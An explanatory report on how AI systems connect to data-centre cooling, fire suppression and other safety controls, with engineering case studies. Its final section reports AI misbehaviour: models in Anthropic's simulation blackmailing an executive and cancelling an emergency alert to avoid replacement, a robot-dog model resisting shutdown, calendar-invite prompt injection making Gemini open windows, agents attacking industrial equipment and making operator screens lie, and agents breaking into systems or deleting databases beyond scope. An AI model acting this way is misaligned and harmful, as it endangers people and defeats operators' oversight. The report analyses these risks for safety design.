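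An accidental release at a Microsoft data centre is a clearer example because there was no fire. On 29 September 2017, the site's fire-suppression system released its inert gas during routine maintenance. Darrow (2017) reports in *How a Fire Alarm Caused a Glitch for Microsoft’s Azure Cloud* that Microsoft confirmed the site was in Ireland. The details come from the company's own status report, which Data Center Dynamics quotes at length, and not from an independent investigation.

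The release shut down the air handlers, as designed, to keep the gas in. The servers kept running, so the temperature rose in parts of the room, and some machines shut down or restarted automatically to prevent heat damage. Staff knew immediately that the gas had been released, but they had to check conditions before restarting the air handlers. It took 35 minutes to get all the air handlers running again and the temperature back to normal.

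By then some servers and storage equipment had stopped in an uncontrolled way, and staff had to troubleshoot and recover them. Customers had trouble reaching some services for 6 hours and 48 minutes, from 13:27 to 20:15 UTC, nearly twelve times as long as the cooling problem lasted. Darrow gives the same times as local, which would make them an hour earlier in UTC.

Everything after the accidental release appears to have worked as intended. The gas caused the air handlers to stop, the servers then overheated, and the heat caused them to stop too. None of these automatic steps depended on whether there was a fire, so the response created a heat hazard when nothing was burning.

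A rough calculation shows how quickly such a chain of events can happen. Suppose a room has 100 kilowatts of servers and 10 tonnes of metal equipment. Metal needs about 0.5 kilojoules to warm one kilogram by one degree, so the equipment absorbs 5,000 kilojoules per degree. The servers give off 100 kilojoules a second, so the equipment warms by one degree every 50 seconds, or 18 degrees in 15 minutes. The walls would absorb some heat, but parts of the room would get hotter than the average. If the air has to stay still for 15 minutes to keep the gas in, the servers can easily overheat before anyone is allowed to turn the fans back on.

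Many computer rooms cut the power along with the fans, which prevents overheating but causes the kind of disorderly shutdown that took Microsoft's staff hours to repair. It would be better for software to start moving work elsewhere and shutting machines down properly as soon as the air handlers stop, while the machines are still cool, because the room will predictably heat up. Linked responses should pass on the cause as well as the symptom, since a server that monitors only its own temperature can't respond until it has started to heat up.

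The designers of such a chain also have to examine what it does when the first step happens by mistake. Testing each response separately would not have exposed the problem in Ireland. A false release can also cause harm without involving the control system. According to Data Center Dynamics, the noise and vibration of escaping gas had damaged hard drives at an ING bank facility a year earlier, taking it offline for ten hours.

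### The 737 MAX: small movements that added up

The main question in the fire cases was whether the system should have responded at all. With Boeing's 737 MAX, how far the response could go mattered just as much. The aircraft had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which affected its handling when the nose was high. Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to compensate. When a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

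On 29 October 2018, one of these sensors gave a false high reading on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. MCAS pushed the nose down, the pilots used their trim switches to bring it back up, and after a few seconds MCAS pushed it down again. This happened more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 189 people on board. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in March 2019 after another false reading, killing 157 people.

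The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time, the equivalent of one-out-of-one voting in smoke detectors. A single faulty sensor could therefore trigger an action that could bring down the aircraft. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee, which investigated the Lion Air crash, listed this reliance on one sensor among the contributing factors.

During development, Boeing had also given MCAS more authority while reducing the evidence it needed to act. The company first intended MCAS for high speeds, where a small movement of the tail stabiliser is enough, and required a second kind of measurement to confirm the manoeuvre. When Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds, it let the software move the stabiliser further and dropped the requirement for a second measurement.

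Even a strict limit on each movement would not have been enough, because MCAS could start afresh after the pilots had intervened. Suppose that each activation moves the stabiliser by *d* and that the pilots then take back *r*. After *n* activations, the stabiliser has moved by

*n* × (*d* − *r*)

If the pilots recover slightly less than they lose each time, the total keeps growing until the stabiliser reaches its mechanical stop. A limit on *d* slows this but does not prevent it.

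The redesign that the US Federal Aviation Administration approved in 2020 addressed each of these weaknesses. MCAS now compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree. It activates only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and it cannot move the stabiliser farther than pilots can counter by pulling on the control column. Comparing two sensors doesn't show which one is wrong, so MCAS will sometimes be off when it would have been useful. That is a good trade if pilots can fly the aircraft without it, but some safety responses have no such fallback.

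The lesson is to limit the total effect of repeated actions to what a person can still undo. The same problem could arise with an AI agent that has permission to mute one smoke detector for ten minutes. If it can renew each mute when it expires, and do the same for other detectors, it can switch off a whole zone for a week without exceeding any single permission.

### Cruise, 2023: a safe state that depended on a wrong guess

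When a driverless car has a problem, it should usually pull over, because stopping in traffic is dangerous. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, this response made an accident much worse. A car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi braked hard, struck her and stopped. It then started moving again to pull over, dragging her along the road beneath it.

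Cruise explained in its recall notice to the US road-safety regulator that the taxi's collision-detection software had misclassified the impact as one from the side. The car was supposed to move out of traffic after a side impact, so it drove off without accounting for the woman underneath. It should have stayed where it was because there was a person on the ground in front of it. Cruise changed the software so that its cars would remain stationary after a collision of this kind.

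The classification was in effect a command, like the output of a smoke classifier that releases gas by itself. It chose between two physical actions, and the car acted on the wrong answer without a separate check. The pull-over was not a useful extra layer of protection, because it relied on the same mistaken picture of the scene as the rest of the car's behaviour.

A car may need to move after a collision, for example if it has stopped on a railway crossing or beside a burning vehicle. But a car that waits unnecessarily can still pull over a minute later, once its sensors or a remote operator have established that nobody is in the way, whereas the harm from dragging someone cannot be undone. A fallback action that moves something heavy therefore needs its own evidence that the way is clear, and failing to detect a person is not such evidence.

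## How are AI systems connected to safety equipment?

The Cruise taxi's collision software and motors were parts of one machine. In a building, the AI and the safety equipment usually come from different suppliers, and whoever installs them sets the AI's authority by deciding how to connect them. For example, an installer could send a model's rack temperature predictions to a weekly report or to the switch that cuts the rack's power.

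The table lists six connections, roughly from least to most authority.

| Connection | What passes | What can act on it | Can the AI inhibit a safety response? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI reads exported data | copies of sensor readings, outward only | staff who read the results | no |
| AI advises an operator | a recommendation | the operator | only if the operator agrees |
| Camera or sensor AI feeds a fire panel | an alarm signal, or none | the panel's voting logic | yes, by staying silent when the panel needs its vote |
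| AI writes setpoints to a building management system | target temperatures and airflows, sometimes on/off commands | the management system and the controllers below it | indirectly, for example by restarting fans that should stay off |
| A model runs inside a PLC | a value within the controller | the PLC's own outputs | yes, if the program lets the value hold back an action |
| A language-model agent uses a tool server | a function call | any equipment the tools reach | yes, if any tool can mute, disable or reset |

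A fire camera's authority over the gas depends on how the installer programs the panel. If the panel releases gas automatically only when two zones agree, and the camera is one of them, a camera that misses one fire in twenty will prevent automatic discharge in those fires, whatever the smoke detectors report. If the camera's alarm alone can trigger a discharge, the camera has more authority over the gas than most AI agents that control cooling will have.

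A setpoint is a target value, such as supply air at 22°C, which ordinary controllers then try to reach. The building management system can fairly easily reject any setpoint outside a fixed range. On/off commands are harder to check because both values are always in range.

A model inside a programmable logic controller sends nothing over the network, so network traffic checks can't inspect its output. Any limit must be in the controller's program or in the wiring after the controller. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies note that some industrial devices with built-in AI may need an internet connection, which could give outsiders a way in.

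A tool server is a program that offers functions to an AI agent and runs them when the agent calls them. The agent's authority depends on how the functions are written. A function that sets one fan's speed lets the agent change only that speed, while a general function for writing to any device lets it write to every device that the server's account can reach.

### Where AI sits in the Purdue model

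Engineers often describe industrial networks with the Purdue model, which arranges equipment in levels by its distance from the physical process. In their 2025 guidance, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners list established and potential uses of AI at each level. The middle column below applies the levels to the data centre.

| Level | In the data centre | AI uses the agencies list |
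|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | smoke detectors, valves, damper motors | supplying data to train models |
| 1: local controllers | PLCs and fan controllers | small pre-trained models that spot anomalies, balance loads or maintain a safe state |
| 2: local supervision | the operator's screen for one cooling plant | spotting early signs of equipment faults |
| 3: site-wide supervision | stored readings from the whole site | predicting maintenance needs, advising operators |
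| 4 and 5: business networks | ticketing, planning and office systems | language models and agents that improve workflows or analyse data |

The agencies say predictive models typically run at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, potentially on data exported from the equipment network. This division seems sensible because a small predictive model gives the same answer to the same readings, while a language model may not.

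One of the level 1 examples in the table is a model that maintains a safe state. This model functions as an automated safety response, so its errors are spurious actuations and failures on demand. Being small and pre-trained makes it easier to test, but doesn't make it a safety instrumented system.

The levels also show only where software runs, not where its commands take effect. An agent on the office network, at level 4, can move dampers at level 0 if its tool server can write to the building management system. The agencies prefer designs that push data out of the equipment network without giving the AI a standing connection back in. An agent that only analyses exported data fits this design, but one that controls fans from outside needs some way to send commands into the network.

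### The path of one command

Suppose an agent reads a maintenance ticket asking it to stop air handler 3 for a filter change, as long as air handler 4 is running. The agent's command could then follow a route like the one proposed in *LC-Opt* (2025), a simulated test environment for AI control of liquid cooling. Under that plan, a fully tested agent would eventually send its validated actions through the building management system to hardware controllers. It would use BACnet or Modbus, two common protocols for building and industrial equipment.

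1. *The tool call.* The agent calls a function with two arguments, "air handler 3" and "off". The name of the person who wrote the ticket and the condition about air handler 4 stay behind in the agent's working text, unless the function has fields for them.
2. *The tool server.* The server confirms that "off" is an allowed value and logs in to the gateway under its own account. From here on, the records may show only that account, with no trace of the agent or the person who made the request.
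3. *The gateway.* The gateway translates the request into the equipment's protocol. A basic Modbus message contains a device number, a code for "write", an address and a value. It has no field for who wants the change or why. Some manuals number addresses from 0 and others from 1, so a careless translation can switch the neighbouring device instead.
4. *The controller.* The controller applies whatever limits someone has programmed into it, such as a minimum running time for the fan. It may have no information about air handler 4, which could have failed since the agent last checked.
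5. *The relay.* The controller changes the current through a small coil, the contacts open, and the fan stops.

If air handler 4 has failed, the room now has no cooling, even though every component downstream of the agent worked as designed. The condition that would have prevented this was written only in a ticket. For a downstream controller to enforce it, someone would have to express it as something the controller can measure, such as airflow from the other unit.

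The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners want logs to identify the AI separately from ordinary machines and users. This would help investigators afterwards but not the controller, because a basic Modbus message can't carry the AI's identity.

A message reporting success can also mislead the agent, because it may mean only that the gateway accepted the command. After the Idaho accident, investigators recommended measuring a valve's position instead of inferring it from the command sent. An agent that needs to know whether a fan has stopped should likewise read an airflow sensor.

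### Google's cooling control and its successors

AI's longest public record of controlling building equipment is in cooling. In 2016, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended settings for data-centre cooling, and operators made the changes by hand. Gamble and Gao (2018) explain in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that the company then gave the system direct control, partly because operators had found that carrying out its recommendations took too much effort and supervision. Other advisory systems could easily be given direct control for the same reason.

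The 2018 version ran in the cloud. Every five minutes it took readings from thousands of sensors, predicted the effects of possible actions and chose the most efficient ones that met its safety constraints. The software checked the chosen actions against limits the operators had set, and the building's control system then checked them against its own limits. Operators could leave AI control at any time, which returned the plant to its ordinary rules. The system also fell back automatically if it violated a constraint. Google deliberately kept the AI within a narrow operating range, giving up some savings.

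Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, reveal more of the mechanism, because their core algorithm is similar to Google's. Reinforcement learning trains software by rewarding good results. With the equipment company Trane, they ran the cooling plants of a university and a mixed-use commercial building. Every five minutes the agent considered 100,000 combinations of setpoints and on/off commands, and it kept only those for which

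μ + ασ ≤ *u*

Here μ is the average prediction of several neural networks for a quantity such as water temperature, σ is how much their predictions differ, α is a chosen degree of caution, and *u* is the limit. If the limit is 8°C and α is 2, a predicted 7.2°C passes when σ is 0.3°C, because the total is 7.8°C, but fails when σ is 0.5°C, because the total is 8.2°C.

The rule makes the agent more careful in unfamiliar conditions, as long as the networks' predictions differ. But networks trained on the same ordinary days might all make the same wrong prediction during a fire. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the rule keeps the plant within its limits only if the predictions are right. The building management system therefore ran its own safety checks and could change an action before passing it on. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), control returned to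 the existing system when no safe action remained.

Unlike a fixed check in the building management system, the agent also retrained every day on the latest data, so the version that ran on Friday differed slightly from the one staff had watched on Monday.

#### A limit or a price

*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the best-documented tests in a working data centre. The AI set fan speeds and water valves in two server rooms at a commercial site in China. The operator first let it control four of a room's eleven cooling units, then six, and finally all eleven. The researchers observed no safety violations in more than 2,000 hours. Some of them worked for a company that helped fund the research.

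During training, the AI's reward fell as each sensor in the cold aisle, where the servers draw in air, approached or passed its temperature limit. For a temperature *T* and a limit ρ, the penalty was a fixed weight multiplied by

ln(1 + e^(*T* − ρ))

Without the weight, the penalty is about 0.05 at three degrees below the limit, 0.69 at the limit and 3.05 at three degrees above it. Because the penalty rises smoothly, a large enough energy saving could outweigh it even above the limit. The penalty was large enough to prevent that in this experiment, but when the team tried other learning methods on a small test rig, two of them saved energy while letting the cold aisle get too warm.

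A check that can reject or correct an AI system's actions is a stronger safeguard than a penalty for unsafe ones. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) describes a system that first learned to imitate existing control and then had its chosen actions corrected. This led to far fewer temperature violations than relying on penalties in the reward.

"Safety" in these experiments mainly means keeping servers cool, so a clean record is weak evidence about fire protection. But the fans that cool the servers also affect how smoke moves, so an AI with no connection to the fire panel could still speed up or delay the detectors' response. An AI that saves energy has good reason to slow the fans, and this one tended to do so. A fan's power rises with the cube of its speed, so running it at 80% speed takes only about 51% of the power (0.8³). The effect on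 the detectors is inferred from the physics, but it would be easy to test them at the fan speeds the AI is likely to choose.

#### What operators use now

The results so far come from sources of very different quality.

| System | What the AI sets | Reported result | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2018 | cooling-plant settings | about 30% better efficiency than before | the company's own account |
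| Trane sites, 2022 | chiller-plant settings | 9% and 13% less energy | the developers' paper, with live comparisons against the usual controller |
| Meta, 2024 | airflow into the server area | 20% less fan energy, 4% less water | the company's own account |
| Zhan and colleagues, 2025 | fan speeds and valves | 14–21% less cooling energy relative to server load | peer-reviewed paper, partly industry-funded |
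| Phaidra, 2026 | coolant setpoints | temperature overshoots 75–80% smaller | vendor's press release |

The Meta figures come from Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024), which describes a pilot that began in 2021. Meta trained its model in a simulator because training it on the live plant might have overheated the servers. By 2024 it was extending the method to its other existing data centres.

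Phaidra sells an agent that controls cooling for liquid-cooled AI servers, whose power use can jump from idle to maximum within seconds (Phaidra, 2026). Ordinary controllers respond only after the coolant warms up, which the company says takes three to five minutes. Phaidra's agent monitors the power supply to the racks instead and adjusts the cooling in under ten seconds. Phaidra says the cloud company CoreWeave is extending the agent across its liquid-cooled servers.

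The company also says that steadier temperatures let operators safely run warmer cooling water. Warmer water saves energy but reduces the margin that would protect the servers if the agent failed or lost its connection. An operator who raises the water temperature because the agent performs well then depends on the agent for protection as well as efficiency, so the fallback also has to work at the new temperature.

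Many suppliers now offer something similar. In Uptime Institute's *The Vendor Perspective* (2026), a survey of data-centre suppliers, 37% already offered AI features and another 25% were developing them, with cooling and energy management the leading uses. Operators are warier, and only one in three would trust AI to control equipment, and 14% to change equipment configurations, according to a survey by the same institute reported in IEEE Spectrum. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) describes the use of deep reinforcement learning in production-scale data centres as still at an early stage.

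The savings figures also warrant caution. In 2016, Google reported cutting cooling energy by up to 40%, but *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that critics faulted the claim for lacking peer review and reproducibility. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that published savings are not always comparable and may not reliably predict what another operator will achieve.

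A bigger change for fire safety may be in the underlying software. The analyst firm S&P Global (2026) finds that buyers want platforms that can trigger automated responses across power and cooling, and that the once separate systems for managing buildings, electrical power and data-centre equipment are converging. An AI agent that can adjust a fan on such a platform might need only one more permission to cut power to a room.

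### AI that detects fires

AI might detect fires sooner and avoid false alarms from sources such as steam or dust. A trained model can analyse how smoke density and temperature change together over time.

*Design and Validation of an Edge-AI Fire Safety System with SmartThings Integration* (2025), a peer-reviewed study from Sungkyunkwan University in South Korea, tests a prototype that detects and extinguishes fires. A small neural network inside the detector examines smoke and heat readings taken every 0.2 seconds. When it finds signs of both smoke and heat, the system aims a nozzle at the fire and discharges a clean agent without waiting for human approval.

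In trials, the prototype detected fires after 5.8 seconds on average and put out flames within 13.2 seconds. It raised no false alarms in simulated non-fire conditions. It also kept working during a simulated cloud connection failure, because detection runs on a processor inside the unit.

The prototype is fast partly because it omits the evacuation delay of a conventional gas panel. Discharging immediately is defensible for a jet of clean agent aimed at one spot, but not for a carbon dioxide system that floods the room. The prototype also starts extracting smoke as soon as it detects a fire, which would remove the gas from a room that relies on total flooding.

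Requiring both smoke and heat reduces false alarms but can delay real ones, just as requiring two zones does. An overheated cable can smoulder for a long time, giving off smoke but little heat, and a warning in a computer room would be most useful at that early stage. The paper is also inconsistent about the network's inputs. In one place it describes a series of smoke and temperature readings, and in another it counts thousands of training images and includes a camera among the inputs. This makes it hard to tell how the system would perform in a different room.

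A short test without false alarms is weak evidence for equipment that has to run for years. If a detector averages *r* false alarms a year, the chance of seeing none in *t* years is e^(−*rt*). To be 95% confident that the rate is below one false alarm in ten years, testers would need about 30 detector-years without one, for example from 30 detectors running for a year in real server rooms. The study's claimed reduction of about 73% in overall risk comes from a risk model, not a count of fires.

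The study cites accuracies of up to 98% from earlier work, but even that would be too low for acting on single pictures. If a camera took one picture a minute and 2% were wrongly classified as fire, it would raise about 29 false alarms a day. Developers therefore have to combine many pictures, or several kinds of sensor, to get a result reliable enough to act on.

An AI can provide much of the benefit of earlier detection without controlling the gas. If a camera alerts staff to a wisp of smoke, they can inspect the rack and shut it down properly, while the conventional detectors still control the discharge. The installer only has to make sure that the lack of a camera alert can never cancel the detectors' alarm.

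## What have AI systems done when given physical or emergency controls?

AI already adjusts cooling plants and looks for smoke in camera images, but no documented case has turned up in which an AI system acted outside its scope by triggering or blocking a building's fire suppression, alarms, doors or power. Evidence about what AI does with such controls comes from accidents with other machines in real use, laboratory tests on real devices, and simulations in which a model only reads and writes text.

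### Physical accidents in real use

The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm linked to AI systems. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, sorts the 148 incidents added to the database between May and July 2026 into groups. Eighteen concern machines and safety in the physical world, including robotaxis, delivery robots, surgical navigation, public-warning systems and autonomous boats. Atherton's description of this group mentions no building equipment. The counts partly reflect what the database's editors chose to research, so they don't measure how often such incidents happen.

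The lack of a recorded case is weak evidence that none has occurred. If an agent muted a smoke detector and no fire followed, nobody would have anything to report. If a bad command released gas, the records might not show that an agent sent it, and the owner could easily blame an equipment fault.

One of the 18 incidents is a failure on demand in an emergency warning system. Google's earthquake alerts for Android phones reportedly underestimated the Kahramanmaraş earthquake in Turkey in February 2023 and failed to send urgent warnings to millions of people. Sending those warnings was within the system's scope. If the low estimate was why they weren't sent, a single error prevented the response, much as a fire camera that fails to detect a fire can prevent the release of suppressant gas when the control panel requires the camera's signal.

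Driverless cars have also obstructed emergency crews. In 2023, San Francisco's fire chief complained that robotaxis were interfering with firefighters, and the police backed the complaint, according to press coverage collected by the AI Incident Database. Atherton lists a Waymo robotaxi that reportedly obstructed an ambulance responding to a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026. When a robotaxi's software can't handle a situation, stopping is often the safest choice for the people inside, but even a car that controls only its own brakes and steering can delay help for others by stopping in front of a fire engine.

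Accounts differ on whether the AI failed in a US Navy accident in June 2025, when an autonomous boat being tested capsized a support boat and threw its captain into the water. OECD's *US Navy's Autonomous Drone Fleet Faces AI Failures and Accidents During Testing* (2025), an AI-generated summary of news reports, attributes the accident to software glitches. According to the title of the AI Incident Database entry, the vessel had received an inadvertent command. If that is right, the boat carried out the command it received but lacked a check on whether it was safe to move, which better navigation software would not have provided.

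### A simulated emergency that models could cancel

The most direct test of AI with an emergency control was entirely simulated. In June 2025, the AI developer Anthropic published an experiment called "Agentic Misalignment", its term for an agent acting against its own organisation to reach a goal. The experiment covered 16 models, including some from OpenAI, Google and Meta, according to TechTalks' *Anthropic research shows the insider threat of agentic misalignment* (2025). In one scenario, a model with access to a fictional company's emails discovered that the company planned to replace it and tried to blackmail the executive responsible.

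A more extreme version gave the model control over an emergency alert. In this fictional scenario, the executive in charge of shutting the model down was trapped in a server room, where the heat and lack of oxygen would kill him. An automatic system had called the emergency services. The model was the company's alert monitor and could cancel alerts that it judged to be of no concern, according to LawAI, a research organisation for AI law. The prompt included a warning that misusing this power was forbidden and could be dangerous, according to the technology writer Katie Baker. Most of the models cancelled the alert anyway, which led to the executive's death in the scenario.

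Parts of this story are realistic. Inert gas can leave a server room short of oxygen, and false alarms are expensive enough that a company might well let an AI inhibit them.

The rest of the story is much less realistic. The software developer Simon Willison called the scenario "particularly contrived". The model faced a threat to its own operation, one person whose death would remove that threat, and a tool that would ensure his death. *Agentic misalignment* (2025), a commentary from the law firm DLA Piper, notes that models chose harmful actions when ethical options were unavailable, and behaved ethically once the threats and goal conflicts were gone. A model may also have treated the story as fiction, which a text-only test can't easily rule out. The share of models that cancelled the alert therefore doesn't estimate how often an AI would cancel a real one. No replication has turned up,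 and neither have results for 2026 models.

The experiment supports the claim that a written prohibition can fail even when it mentions the danger. A contrived example is enough to show this, because a prohibition that works only in ordinary conditions is of little use in an emergency. But a scenario built to provoke the behaviour is weak evidence for LawAI's broader conclusion that current models have "virtually no hard red lines" when their goals or continued operation are at stake.

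DLA Piper reports that a conflict between goals could be enough, even without a threat to the agent's own operation. The cooling agent from the earlier example faces a mild conflict of this kind whenever a smoke alarm stops the fans it is supposed to keep running. The experiment did not test whether such an everyday conflict has any effect.

Even an AI that hardly ever cancels a real alert could do harm that its owners would not notice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 buildings each have 50 false alerts a year and one real emergency every five years. An AI monitor cancels 98% of the false alerts and, by mistake, 1% of the real ones:

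- false alerts cancelled: 1,000 × 50 × 0.98 = 49,000 a year
- real alerts cancelled: 1,000 × 0.2 × 0.01 = 2 a year

Each owner would have 49 fewer pointless callouts a year and could expect to lose a real alert only once in 500 years. Across the group, two emergencies a year would go unanswered, but no owner could learn the error rate from their own experience. An owner who trusted the monitor because of its record would be relying almost entirely on how it had handled false alerts.

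### A home assistant that opened the windows

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, tested Google's Gemini assistant with real household devices, using only their own accounts and homes. An attacker would have needed just the victim's email address.

The researchers hid instructions in a calendar invitation. When the user asked about upcoming meetings, the assistant read the invitation, including the hidden instructions. Later in the conversation, the user made an ordinary remark, and the assistant opened the windows, switched on the boiler or turned on the lights, depending on the test, though the user hadn't asked it to.

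Google had divided the assistant into parts, and the part that read the calendar could not operate the home devices or start the part that did. This separation limited what each part could do directly. But the calendar part passed its results to a coordinating model with access to everything, so an outsider's hidden instructions influenced that model and reached the devices by a route the design allowed.

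The same could happen in a building where one agent reads maintenance tickets and another adjusts equipment such as fans. Denying the first agent control of the fans gives little protection if the second treats the first's summary as an instruction.

The researchers rated each attack by its worst kind of impact and by how likely they judged it to be:

| Action | Safety impact | Privacy impact | Financial impact | Overall risk |
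|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening the windows | severe | critical | negligible | critical |
| Switching on the boiler | moderate | negligible | minor | high |
| Turning on the lights | moderate | negligible | minor | high |

Opening the windows got the highest overall rating because of privacy, since someone could photograph the resident. On safety alone, it would rate one step lower on the researchers' scale, at "very high", because a burglar could climb in. The researchers classed all three attacks as very likely, but this score measures how easy an attack is, based on factors such as the equipment, skill and time it takes, and not how often anyone has tried one.

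The scale's top safety rating is only for effects that could kill the user, such as someone hijacking a moving car. None of the three household actions reached that level, and a resident could easily undo all of them. Releasing carbon dioxide into an occupied room, which nobody could undo, would get the top rating.

The researchers told Google about the attacks on 22 February 2025. In a statement for the paper that June, the company listed its changes:

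- The assistant asks users to confirm sensitive actions more often.
- It handles web links more strictly.
- Classifiers look for hidden instructions in the material it reads.

Nassi and colleagues estimated that countermeasures could reduce the risks to between very low and medium. Google's statement called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had recorded the attacks on video.

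For physical devices, confirmation is probably the most important of these changes, because it can still stop an action after the classifiers have missed the hidden text. But it depends on the user reading the request, which is reasonable to expect when an assistant asks to open a window and less so when a building agent asks for approval hundreds of times a day.

Similar manipulation has already caused financial losses in real use. Atherton lists a May 2026 case in which someone reportedly used a disguised message to make an AI-linked trading bot transfer $200,000 in digital tokens.

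### Robots and the stop button

Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* describes a laboratory demonstration by a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour. A language model was assigned to patrol a room using a robot dog, which it controlled by seeing through the dog's camera and sending movement commands. Pressing a big red button in the room would shut the dog down at its next action.

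When the model saw someone press the shutdown button, it sometimes acted to prevent the shutdown. An explicit instruction to allow shutdown made this less common but did not eliminate it in simulated trials.

The model had a chance to respond to the button because the shutdown came only with the next action. An emergency stop that cuts power to the motors directly gives the model no such chance. The demonstration is therefore evidence against a stop command that runs through the software it is supposed to stop, but it provides little evidence about separately wired emergency stops.

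Something similar reportedly happened in ordinary use in February 2026. According to an entry that Atherton lists, an agent built with the OpenClaw software tried to delete a Meta researcher's emails despite her commands to stop.

Researchers disagree about why models resist shutdown. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined an earlier Palisade test, which took place entirely in software, and attributed Gemini 2.5 Pro's resistance to a misguided attempt to finish its main task. The resistance disappeared once the prompt made clear that complying with a shutdown took priority.

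On this view, the model had two conflicting instructions and no rule for choosing between them. In the robot trials, some resistance remained even with an explicit instruction to allow shutdown. This does not refute the view, because telling a model to allow shutdown is not quite the same as telling it to give shutdown priority over everything else.

Whether a machine can resist being stopped matters more to the person stopping it than why it resists. If DeepMind is right, stating clear priorities is an easy improvement that every operator should make. But operators would have to anticipate each conflict, and without testing, a patrol task doesn't look like a reason to resist a stop button.

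Other laboratory tests examined whether people could talk robots into doing harm. In the Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue*, a researcher describes how a team used only text to manipulate a range of AI-controlled robots into hazardous behaviour. The robots refused openly malicious commands, such as an order to hit someone, but complied when the researchers presented a request as part of a fictional story.

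A safeguard that judges the wording of a request has a particular weakness when the model controls equipment, because many requests can lead to the same movement. An agent might refuse to release gas on people but agree to "test the valve" for an annual inspection, even though both involve opening the same valve. The danger depends on facts the request may not mention, such as whether anyone is in the room.

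### Models that were told to attack industrial equipment

In the tests described so far, the models had legitimate access to the equipment and misused it. The US consultancy Booz Allen tested whether models could gain access by themselves. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) reports that the models achieved all eight attack goals in an isolated laboratory. The laboratory imitated a factory, with hundreds of devices, real controllers, sensors, a motor drive and a robot arm. In the final test, a model found the arm, took control of it and moved it.

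The rules required the models to wait for a person's approval before anything physical happened, so the result shows that models can reach and operate such equipment, but not that they would do so without permission. Booz Allen sells security services, which gives it an interest in alarming results.

In one run, a model identified a protective relay, a device that trips circuit breakers when it senses an electrical fault. The model recognised that the relay was critical to safety and worked out a possible way to take control of it. In another run, a model found a gateway that already had open connections to 14 devices, including every programmable controller the model had identified. Anyone who took over that gateway would have authority over all 14 devices, however carefully the owner had protected each one.

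That model also found that it could send commands to the controllers and "make the operator screens lie" at the same time. Anyone supervising the AI from those screens would then be checking its actions against false information. The panel's lights were also misleading in the Idaho accident, but only because of a fault.

Firewalls and other network defences slowed the models or flagged their activity, but the models often found another route. In two small examples, the obstacle was at the equipment itself. One controller at first rejected a command to stop, and in one run a local setting prevented a model from starting a motor remotely.

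In the fastest reported run, a model went from the network's outer boundary to acting in the network's control zone in just over 16 minutes. A night guard who needs 20 minutes to reach an unstaffed site would arrive too late. The models mostly used the devices' normal protocols and default passwords, so their advantage was speed more than new techniques.

*PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that in 75 of 240 runs, agents' write access to real industrial controllers led to sustained effects in simulated physical processes, and the benchmark's protection logic did not prevent those effects.

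There is less evidence from real attacks. In May 2026, the security company Dragos reported that an intruder had used commercial AI against several Mexican government organisations, and that the AI had picked out a water-management system as a possible target. There was no evidence that the intruder reached the controls. Help Net Security also reports recent attacks on water utilities in at least seven US states, which caused flooding and loss of pressure, and an attack that shut down a British gas-turbine plant for four days. Nobody has publicly attributed the US or British attacks to AI.

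### Agents that left their scope on computer networks

In 2026, AI agents repeatedly went beyond their authorised scope on computer networks, mostly during security tests and sometimes with normal safeguards reduced. *From chatbots to hackers* (Sharma, 2026) describes how around 700 OpenAI agents working on hacking exercises in July broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, although nobody had assigned it as a target. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and initially found three incidents (about 0.002%) in which its models had entered real organisations' systems, after a configuration error connected them to the live internet. The UK's AI Security Institute found unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs (about 8%). These incidents show that agents may use access that nobody meant them to have, and a building agent could have such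 access to a fire panel. They do not show that an agent managing cooling would seek out a fire panel, because the tests set the agents hacking tasks and the reported targets were computer systems. The two rates come from different tests, and neither is a reliable estimate for buildings.

The Anthropic incidents are also relevant to physical equipment because the models had been told, incorrectly, that they were working in a simulation. Developers often train and test building-control agents on simulated plants. If someone leaves a test agent connected to a live gateway, it may carry out what it takes to be a simulated emergency shutdown on a real building. Even an agent that would never knowingly risk harming anyone could do this, since it would have no reason to think anyone was there.

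Commenting on the Hugging Face break-in in Zee News' *AI goes rogue?*, the data scientist Rumman Chowdhury says the structural problem is that agents are "given tools and credentials they do not need". She warns against treating the break-in as a machine's rebellion that calls for a big off switch. Her explanation also fits physical controls well, because it requires no assumption about what an agent is trying to achieve.

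Agents doing ordinary work have caused damage too. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes an agent that misinterpreted a routine task at a rental-management software company and deleted the live database and all the backups, causing a 30-hour outage. The mistake was so destructive because the agent controlled both the data and the means of recovering it. A building agent would be in the same position if it could switch off the cooling and also mute the overheating alarms.

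OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026) links at least two outages at Amazon's cloud business, one lasting 13 hours, to unauthorised changes by the company's coding agent, Kiro. Amazon blamed user error. Both explanations could be true if someone gave Kiro too much access and Kiro then used it badly. Like the PocketOS account, the OECD account is an AI-generated summary, so its details may be unreliable.

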